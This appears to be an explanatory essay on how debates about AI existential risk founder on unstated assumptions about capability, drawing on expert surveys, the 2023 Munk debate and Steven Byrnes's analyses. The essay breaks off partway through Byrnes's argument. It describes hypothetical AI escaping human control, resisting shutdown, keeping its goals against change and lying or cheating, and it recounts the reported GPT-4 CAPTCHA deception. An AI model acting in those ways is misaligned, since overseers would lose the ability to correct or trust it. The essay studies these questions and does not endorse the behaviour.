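# How public arguments about AI risk break down over unstated capability assumptions

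## The dispute over AI risk and the assumptions beneath it

The dispute over AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity would never recover. For decades, mostly specialists debated it. In May 2023, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People who disagree about the risk are often also thinking of AI systems with different capabilities.

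An invented conversation shows how an argument about AI risk can break down over unstated assumptions about capability. Ruth tells her colleague Omar that AI could escape human control, perhaps permanently. Omar says it is only software. He uses it every day, and it writes what he asks for and stops when he closes the window. Ruth replies that one day nobody will be able to close the window. Omar concludes that Ruth gets her ideas from films, while she thinks he has never seriously considered the matter.

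Omar is right about the chatbot on his office computer, which takes in text and returns text. Ruth is picturing a system that nobody has built yet, one that plans over months, runs on many machines at once, outwits the people supervising it and pursues a goal that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching. If it existed, her worry would follow fairly directly. Omar's remark would still be true of that system, since it is software too, so the two of them disagree over what the word "only" implies.

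### What the terms refer to

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They mention the philosopher Toby Ord's broad definition of existential catastrophe, which includes inescapable dystopias, but prefer to reserve the term for extinction because most of the AI discussion is about extinction. Surveys often add permanent "disempowerment", in which people may survive but no longer control what happens to them.

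The chatbots most people now know run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM starts as a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple processing units, with connections whose strengths, or weights, can be adjusted. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that no programmer writes these abilities in by hand. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and a growing share of recent progress has come from this later work.

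Reinforcement learning is one of the later training methods. The system tries something, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. While training on text prediction moves a model towards what people have already written, reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, which can include methods nobody has shown the model.

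Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a system that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all relevant domains.

### Four parts of a capability assumption

A capability assumption is a belief, often unstated, about the AI system a speaker is discussing. It has four parts: the kind of system and how its developers built it, its level of ability, its freedom to act, and when it arrives. Ruth and Omar differ on all four.

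Omar is picturing a tool that predicts text, while Ruth is picturing an agent with goals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar split between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems. The choice of picture affects much of the argument that follows. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* contrasts a system that optimises a specified objective, which presents an unsolved control problem, with one trained to predict the record of human life, which may already contain some of the structure of human values. The two pictures also leave out possibilities. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind,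 in a post quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), questioned the habit of treating future AI as a separate species and pointed out that an agent can still be a tool.

Omar and Ruth assume different levels of ability. He has in mind a competent assistant, while she has in mind something better than people at planning and persuasion. Some dangers require more ability than others. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish accidents and misuse of AI, such as someone using it to help make a biological weapon, from AI that pursues goals against human interests. Only the latter typically assumes AGI or superintelligence. So when Omar says that the chatbot is nowhere near clever enough to take over, he gives Ruth a decent answer but doesn't address the concerns of a neighbour who worries about home-made pathogens.

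The same model can have very different amounts of freedom to act, which is easy to confuse with ability. Omar's chatbot returns a draft, and Omar decides whether to send it. If the same model is connected to a company's servers, with passwords and permission to run commands, its output can take effect before anyone reads it. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes AI agents that have already completed tasks in ways their controllers never intended. Those cases still fall some way short of Ruth's scenario. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Their evidence stopped at December 2025, and the field changes quickly, so that judgment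 may be out of date.

Omar describes what AI *is* and Ruth describes what it *could* do, but neither mentions a year. In spring 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring forecasting survey, estimated when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a middle date of 2050, with a one-in-four chance of its coming by 2039 and a one-in-four chance of its coming after 2065. An expert with those beliefs could agree with Omar about the next ten years and with Ruth about the century.

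With their unstated assumptions filled in, Omar's claim is that this year's office chatbot, which acts only through the person reading its output, cannot escape human control. Ruth's claim is that a future agent might escape it if that agent is more capable than its supervisors and free to act on many computers. The two claims are compatible. Omar and Ruth may well still disagree about whether or when such an agent will exist. For example, Ruth may expect one by 2040 and Omar may expect it never, but they have not yet discussed that forecast.

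Each of them relied on an implicit premise, a step that an argument depends on but its speaker never states. "It is only software, so it cannot escape" depends on the premise that people can always stop software. Ruth's argument depends on the premise that somebody will build her agent and connect it to the world. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) extracts such premises from podcast interviews. In one of its examples, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and leaves listeners to supply the premise that nobody has ever managed anything like it. Omitting steps is normal and usually harmless, but it causes trouble when the listener supplies a different premise from the one the speaker had in mind.

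A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue in a dispute. Whether anyone will build Ruth's agent before 2040 may not be a crux for Omar, though it looks like one. He might accept that the agent is coming and still not worry, because he trusts governments and companies to contain it. His crux would then be whether they can, and discussing the speed of AI progress would not change his view of the risk.

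### What a single probability leaves out

Public argument tends to reduce all of this to one number, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, or "p(doom)". Estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers every figure a wild guess but thinks such a catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, gives 10% to 20% and says that any such estimate is a gut feeling.

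Estimates of existential risk from AI also vary widely among AI researchers, not just among famous people with strong opinions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 LLMs. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, so their agreement doesn't show that people agree.

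The survey asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It specified neither a system nor a date. Two researchers could both have answered 5%, one picturing a terrorist with a chatbot and the other a superintelligence in 2090. Figures from different sources also refer to different outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an MIT study of 272 experts counted as catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack could meet that definition through financial losses alone, though hardly anyone would call it doom.

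Small changes to a question's wording may also matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people arriving at a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%, but their version of the survey question added the word "unimpeded". They had also chosen to attend the event and answered more than two years after the researchers did, so nobody can say how much of the gap the extra word explains.

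LEAP shows more clearly how the assumed system affects risk estimates, because its organisers stated the assumption. In May and June 2026 they asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer for the period to 2100 as 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress, which is roughly what Omar assumes, meant AI that remains a capable assistant. Rapid progress, which is roughly what Ruth assumes, meant AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

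A little arithmetic shows why the single number hides so much. Suppose for simplicity that progress must be either rapid (R) or slow (S). The overall probability of catastrophe (C) is then

P(C) = P(R) × P(C given R) + P(S) × P(C given S).

The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepts those estimates and thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely arrives at an overall risk of 6%. Someone else might keep the 2% for slow progress but think rapid progress has only a one-in-ten chance of happening and a 42% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, which also gives 6%. These two people report the same risk but disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how dangerous it would be. People can also agree completely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still report different risks, because a person certain of slow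 progress says 2% and a person certain of rapid progress says 10%.

The panel's fivefold gap is large, but far smaller than the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Part of the remaining difference may come from assuming systems more capable than those in the rapid scenario, since AI that matches the best humans need not be superintelligent. Another part comes from disagreement about what the same system would lead to. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected warning events to bring protective rules before deaths reached the threshold, and others did not.

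Speakers can state what level of capability they are assuming. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, researches alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In a passage quoted by Axios, he wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". Because he specifies superintelligence, a critic can dispute his claim without guessing what kind of AI he means.

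### Rival explanations of the quarrel

Some of the wider dispute may work like Ruth and Omar's. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* claims that quarrels over AI policy look like clashes of values but often grow out of unstated assumptions about facts. Its best illustration is a pair of statements from 2023. Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. People whose expectations differ this much will find each other's policies baffling and may blame the disagreement on bad character.

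The illustration shows that forecasts differ, but not whether people's forecasts shape their policy views or the reverse. Second Thoughts acknowledges that some people choose their expectations to suit the regulation they want. Field's two clusters have the same weakness. Experts who see AI as a tool also tend to think that people can simply switch it off and that others overstate the risk, but this correlation does not show which belief came first. Field's sample was also small, with about one in ten of those invited replying, and most of its safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

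One rival explanation is that the dispute does come from differing values. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes factions competing over power, resources and accountability, with some participants following their conscience and others the money. On this account, Ruth and Omar could agree on every detail of the machine and still fight over whose problems deserve attention first. People's priorities can also differ from their probability estimates. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name something else as the greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, the answers were very different from the usual alarm about existential risk.

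Group loyalty may also explain the dispute. Field says the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults, and Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on AGI threats as a sceptic to sitting through a service in someone else's church. If loyalty drives the dispute, people's opinions on logically separate questions should correlate, and Cosmos Institute observes that they often do. But it attributes this more to temperament than to group membership, and a shared capability assumption would produce the same correlation. A sharper test is whether people change their minds when a crux is resolved against them, even though their friends do not.

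The last rival explanation concerns standards of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In the argument over SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, the writer Scott Alexander thought it sensible to prevent harms before they arise, while the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to regulating a new technology on almost entirely speculative risks. Some of this disagreement may again rest on a hidden factual assumption, as Second Thoughts suggests, because waiting is reasonable only if warnings will come in time. But suppose that Ruth and Omar expect the same machine on the same date, both put the chance of disaster at one in twenty, and agree that a warning may or may not come. Ruth could still want rules now and Omar could still want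 to see some damage first, and no further fact about the machine would settle their disagreement.

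## How a debate changes its question and its terms

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not. The event was one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

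Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count put support at 61%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing against the motion, which leaves support at about 64% and makes LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The swing doesn't show this, because it is a net figure and would also be three points if 20% of the audience had moved one way and 17% the other. It is also unclear how many people answered the email, so the change may be due to chance.

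The motion mentioned no kind of AI and no date. An earlier Munk debate had been more specific. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that Mitchell and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued over whether the "quest for true AI" was "one of the great existential risks of our time". Nobody defined "true AI", but the wording at least gave a goal, a period and a ranking of the risk. In 2023 the speakers had to supply all three themselves, and they chose different ones.

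### What the four speakers expected

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed each speaker before the debate for The Hub, a Canadian media outlet. Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be very close. He pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already write code well, and that many people expected superhuman intelligence within one or two years. He described three routes to extinction: an AI relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal, a person using AI to kill as many people as possible, and a gradual loss of control as companies and armies that rely on AI outcompete those that don't.

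Bengio was less certain about the date. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he believed LLMs still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. Researchers might find what was missing in a few years or in decades. He had changed his mind because the recent advances came from more computing power and data, with no new science.

LeCun thought LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe" but would never reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger. He bet that steerable systems that could reason and plan would replace them within five years. He expected engineers to build human-level AI deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than people. He gave no date for it, though Bengio named him among the experts who thought it could come in just a few years.

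Mitchell did not think LLMs could have the same kind of knowledge as people, because people learn by acting on the world from infancy while LLMs only learn passively from text. She also said the AI systems of 2023 had no desires or agency of their own. She declined to guess what AI would be like in 500 years, but she saw no evidence that it would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace everything people do.

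LeCun agreed with Mitchell about whether LLMs would lead to human-level AI, but he was closer to Bengio on whether such AI was coming at all. A vote for or against the motion could not reflect both positions.

### Five ways of talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote an analysis of the debate soon afterwards. He supports the motion and, when pressed for a number, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years above 50%. But he criticised both sides and found five ways in which they had talked past each other.

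The most damaging change was to the question itself. The speakers were supposed to discuss whether AI research poses an existential threat, but they kept drifting into whether dangerous AI would arrive soon and whether it would come from LLMs. These questions are easy to confuse because each is a narrower version of the one before. But a "no" to the narrow question leaves the broad one open. LLMs could be a dead end and some other line of research could still produce a dangerous system, which is what Byrnes believes. A "yes" doesn't settle the broad question either, since an LLM could reach human-level ability next year and turn out to be easy to control. Byrnes illustrates the point about timing with a giant meteor. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat just because it was a hundred years away.

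Byrnes was most annoyed with his own side. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that people need to worry only if dangerous AI is less than twenty years away. But Bengio had said in his interview with The Hub that people needed to start working on the problem now, whether dangerous AI was three years away or thirty. Bengio may have put it less carefully on stage, or Byrnes may have read too much into Bengio's emphasis on recent progress.

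A number from the debate also changed from an estimate of what AI would be able to do into an estimate of how likely it was to destroy humanity. One published summary gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to correct it. The figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

The debaters also talked past each other about whether to count the efforts people will make to prevent a disaster. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to recognise the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires that spread through a city, which are not much of a problem to an outsider because the fire brigade stops them, but are a very serious problem to the head of the brigade. He thought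 this was only a minor source of confusion. When a reader asked whether LeCun accepted that the risk was real, Byrnes said no. He pointed out that humanity would also go extinct if everyone jumped off a cliff at once, but nobody calls that an existential risk because it isn't going to happen. He thinks LeCun sees AI extinction in much the same way.

Byrnes says all four speakers and the moderator also moved between whether AI is a serious problem and what the government should do about it, without seeming to notice. Believing that something is a serious problem is different from wanting the government to ban it. Byrnes considers alcoholism a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. Similarly, despite his fears about AI, he was mildly against the ban on training large models that campaigners were then proposing.

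He also accuses both sides of making real arguments in ways that signalled which kind of person ought to believe them. The interviews contain many examples. LeCun called a machine that suddenly becomes superintelligent "science fiction", and Tegmark compared people who dismissed the danger to the characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film about a comet that the authorities refuse to take seriously.

The last confusion was over priorities. Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replies that by this logic everything is a distraction from everything else, and climate change would be a distraction from obesity. He also thinks she assumes what she needs to prove, because if AI has more than a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within fifty years, it deserves attention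 whatever else is going on.

### Why timing and priorities might belong in the question

The sceptics have a good reply to Byrnes. The motion was about research and development, which people were already doing in 2023, and LLMs were its most prominent product. Whether that work threatened anyone depended on where it was heading. If LLMs would not lead to dangerous AI, the supporters of the motion needed to tell the audience what else would.

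Timing can also change the probability of disaster. If a dangerous system arrives later, engineers have longer to study weaker versions and governments have longer to regulate it. LeCun relied on this when he said that demanding safe AI in 2023 was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. Engineers later did make them safe. A meteor is different, because its size and course are already fixed. One reader of Byrnes's analysis added that several space agencies could check a meteor's path independently, while no comparable bodies could check a forecast about LLMs. Another reader answered that people would still take the meteor seriously even if astronomers could say only that they couldn't rule out an impact. That seems to me a fair limit on the sceptics' reply, because a later date can lower the probability of disaster but can't eliminate it.

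The argument about priorities is harder to dismiss than Byrnes first allowed. Besides Mitchell, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the same month how much attention extinction deserved, and Nick Clegg of Meta later said that AI's present problems deserved people's full attention. One reader asked Byrnes to imagine a government that spends billions rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting causes that would save far more people per dollar. Byrnes agreed that money given to one cause is not available for another, but he thought such trade-offs led back to the original question. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people within twenty years, while simpler AI is certain to worsen inequality within one year. The first danger has an expected toll of 800 million deaths. Someone who still puts inequality first probably thinks the 10% is absurd, in which case the two sides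 should argue about that figure. Byrnes later added that causes also compete for status, which may explain why people get so heated about the ranking.

Salvaggio gives the sceptics' best reason for arguing from systems that exist. Only imagination limits speculation about future AI, so it is no guide to which harms to deal with first, while there is ample evidence of harm from systems that put people in the wrong categories. He also thinks belief in AGI is itself dangerous, because people who expect superhuman AI in six to ten years may trust today's brittle systems with work those systems can't do. Mitchell made a similar complaint about descriptions of existing systems. The press had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She found that GPT-4 could not access the web, and that a person had prompted it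 throughout, suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in.

People can check claims about existing systems, as Mitchell did, but those claims go out of date. In 2023 she could answer the CAPTCHA story by pointing out that a person had carried out every step. Developers have since built agents that carry out steps themselves. Salvaggio also complains, as Byrnes does, that people talk as if all AI were LLMs, although the two disagree about almost everything else.

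### Where the real disagreements may lie

Byrnes proposed a crux for each of his opponents, and he thought the one with LeCun was technical. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Based on his work on brain-like AGI, Byrnes believes the same design would produce an AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. If LeCun came to accept this, Byrnes expects he would drop many of his other arguments too. For example, LeCun says that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people who have it, but that only works if somebody knows how to build a powerful AI that does what good people want.

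LeCun's account partly bears this out. He told The Hub that he had a possible solution, but nobody had built it yet, so he did not know whether it worked. A moment later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." He also said that if engineers found they couldn't make human-level AI safe, they simply wouldn't build it, just as people in the 1950s gave up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets. He could lose the technical argument to Byrnes and still believe this. Tegmark answered that companies that hold back lose to companies that don't. So LeCun's position may depend on whether companies would stop, which no argument about the design of an AI can settle. His trust in engineers bothered Gans, an economist in the audience. Gans opposed the motion before and after the debate, but wrote in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that LeCun had made him very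 nervous about leaving safety to the scientists.

For Mitchell, Byrnes listed four claims that he would try to persuade her of:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than thirty years away.
- Thirty years still counts as the foreseeable future, as it does in climate policy.
- An AI could have common sense about facts without having any about right and wrong.
- A danger can be real even though nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, nobody would wait for a model before worrying.

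Mitchell could accept all four items on Byrnes's list and still oppose the motion, because the list doesn't address two of her objections. She told The Hub that she did not expect AI to become an existential threat because society's institutions and technologies form layers that protect it from sudden shocks. She also thought misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route to disaster, and doubted that AI would give them a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity.

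Gans thought that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, and that the rest was optimism against pessimism, with no solid evidence to bring them together. He was right about the overlap, since both took misuse seriously and neither thought GPT-4 was about to destroy anyone. But their remaining disagreement was partly factual, because people can look for evidence on whether AI would let a small group do far more damage than existing technology does. Gans's own argument also shows that someone can oppose the motion without relying on timing. He assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive, then argued that it would have little reason to fight humanity and would face its own control problem whenever it tried to build a smarter successor.

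### A test for arguments about words

Byrnes's point about common sense is partly about language. People use the phrase both for knowing that mice are smaller than elephants and for knowing that it is wrong to murder a friend, so two people can disagree about whether AI will have common sense without disagreeing about what AI will be like. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they no longer disagree.

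To apply the test, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Chalmers gives a rough way to check that it is part of the dispute. If the parties agreed that the new sentence was true, they should also agree that the original was true, and likewise if they agreed that it was false. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was about more than words; otherwise it was probably verbal, except in rare cases where the language has no other way to express the idea. When the argument is over what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label.

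Suppose Ruth says that AGI will be dangerous and Omar says it won't. Omar is using the LEAP survey's definition, a commercial system that beats professionals at non-physical work. Ruth has in mind something closer to high-level machine intelligence, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, says exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Ruth's definition includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper than people, but they only have to be feasible. Omar's allows the machines to cost five times as much as people, but requires a product that somebody sells.

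First, Ruth and Omar stop saying "AGI" and synonyms such as "human-level AI". They call Omar's system AGI-1 and Ruth's AGI-2. Then each says how dangerous both systems would be. Ruth might say that AGI-1 would be manageable, because it would still need people to run the power stations and factories. Omar might say that AGI-2 would be dangerous, because it wouldn't need them. If so, they agree about both systems and were only arguing about what "AGI" means. But if Omar says that AGI-2 would also be safe, they have a real disagreement about AGI-2 and don't need to discuss AGI-1.

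They may still mean different things by "dangerous", so they repeat the test on that word. Ruth proposes a new sentence: "If companies build AGI-2, people will lose the ability to shut it down." She accepts it and Omar rejects it, but they still need to check that this is what they were arguing about. Suppose Omar came to accept the sentence but still thought AGI-2 would be safe, because he expected it to treat people well. Then they disagree about how AGI-2 would behave, and they should discuss that instead of whether people could shut it down.

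The test is limited because both definitions describe what a system can do, but not its goals or how much freedom people give it. Ruth and Omar could agree to talk only about AGI-2 while she still pictured an agent and he pictured a tool. They might also never discover that they disagreed if both said that AGI-2 would be dangerous, but she meant that it would escape control and he meant that it would put people out of work.

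The dispute over the Munk motion is what Chalmers calls partly verbal. LeCun and Bengio seem to have meant different things by "threat", since LeCun took into account the precautions he expected engineers to take, while Bengio was asking for precautions. Without that word, they could have asked whether human-level AI would stay under control if companies took only the care they normally take with new technology. They would still have disagreed, because LeCun thought it would and Bengio thought it might well not.

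### When the choice of word matters

An argument over definitions may not be a waste of time. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) argues that people can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree, because they are arguing about how everyone ought to use it. The paper calls this a metalinguistic negotiation. Two people who apply the word "good" to quite different kinds of conduct may mean different things by it, but neither will be satisfied with separate labels such as good-1 and good-2. Calling conduct good recommends it, and each wants people to recommend the right conduct.

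Chalmers accepts that words matter in law and contracts, and with terms such as "torture" and "terrorism", whose use affects how people treat an act. "AGI" and "existential threat" can work in the same way. If a law placed special duties on anyone who built AGI, a company and its regulator could agree on everything a system did and still have good reason to argue over whether it counted as AGI. Salvaggio notes that when a model produces misleading output, some people call it a system failure and others talk of the rise of deceptive machines. He prefers the first description because it makes people trust the system less, while the second makes it seem like something that thinks and schemes. The two camps could agree on what the model did and still seriously disagree about what the public should call it.

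In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that these negotiations explain less than they seem to, because they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Ruth and Omar could agree on exactly what counts as an existential threat and still disagree about how much present comfort people should give up to avoid one. They could also argue about the label simply because one of them wanted to follow the dictionary. When an argument about a definition drags on, it helps to ask what would change if one side won. If a law or a budget depends on the definition, the argument may well be worth having, but it doesn't settle whether the system would kill anyone.

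### The same future in two descriptions

Even people who receive a definition may picture different things. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 the same question about every occupation, and that forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

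The 69-year gap is very odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complicated task, so once machines can do every task, there should be little or nothing in any occupation that people still do better. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and both excluded jobs where being human is the point, such as jury service. Other surveys found a similar gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

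Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, and the wording may not be the only reason. They told only the researchers who answered about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation harder for them to believe. Most questions went to only some of the participants, so many researchers may never have had to compare the two descriptions.

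Forecasts also differed widely when the definition stayed the same and only the form of the question changed. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and asked others how likely this was within ten, twenty or fifty years. The 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

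These dates record what researchers thought in 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. But they show how little a debater learns from hearing that human-level AI is "decades away". In the 2022 survey, the last before the Munk Debate, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Speakers could have quoted that survey accurately to make human-level AI sound either close or remote.

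## Scaled chatbots or brain-like agents

People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive may still disagree about how it will work, and this affects what they conclude from the AI they already use. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer had tried the latest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The interviewer found that it had become surprisingly capable while staying friendly and open to correction, and wondered what this implied about the risk. Many users have similarly noticed that LLMs mostly behave decently, though they make mistakes and sometimes cheat. An optimist expects more capable AI to behave decently too. Byrnes accepts this observation about LLMs but expects superintelligence to be ruthless, because he expects it to work differently.

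Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how both can be reasoning correctly. Write E for the observation that today's LLMs behave decently. Then

odds that future AI is safe, after E = odds before E × P(E given safe future AI) ÷ P(E given dangerous future AI).

Suppose Ruth and Omar both start with even odds that superintelligence will be safe. Omar expects it to be an LLM with more training, and thinks today's LLMs are twice as likely to behave well if the later system will be safe. Their good behaviour raises his odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance of safety. Ruth expects a different kind of algorithm, and thinks today's LLMs would behave just as well whether that algorithm turned out safe or dangerous. She therefore stays at 50%, and more examples of well-behaved chatbots wouldn't change her estimate.

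### Why each camp finds the other strange

Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025) tried to explain why pessimists and optimists about AI risk baffle each other. Pessimists like Byrnes expect powerful AI to seek power ruthlessly. Optimists reply that humans and LLMs plainly don't behave like that, and accuse the pessimists of abstract theorising. Byrnes thought the pessimists owed the optimists an explanation of why people aren't ruthless.

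Byrnes's answer is a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. He believes the brain learns by reinforcement, with pain, for example, counting as bad and food as good when a person is hungry. Approval Reward makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them. It also works with imagined audiences, so people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks it may fire thousands of times a day. Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and he attributes it to groups of brain cells whose existence he infers.

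He gives the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor fifteen years later. On his account, she is driven by the pride she feels now in having an admirable plan rather than by the distant payoff, since her brain has never experienced the reward of being a doctor. People are so used to this that they get suspicious when someone starts on a long plan that nobody would admire. But pessimists about AI assume that an artificial agent will make such plans all the time.

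The same gap affects intuitions about changing one's goals. Most people think it is healthy for their goals to change over the years. But an AI that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until it succeeds, because it would be less likely to find a cure if it stopped wanting one.

Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would produce anything like Approval Reward. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, he expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules. An AI that learns by reinforcement would therefore lack Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, which they don't know how to do. LLMs are different because they copy people, and they show at least some of the same behaviour. Optimists think this may last, and pessimists think it will break down as LLMs improve. In December Byrnes declined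 to take a side because he didn't expect LLMs to lead to AGI.

### Byrnes's argument in steps

Two months later he published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with a fictional optimist. ASI is artificial superintelligence. By a ruthless sociopath he means a system that would lie, cheat or steal whenever it paid to, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. The argument runs as follows:

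1. Some future AI will build up innovative companies over many years or invent new branches of science. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones.
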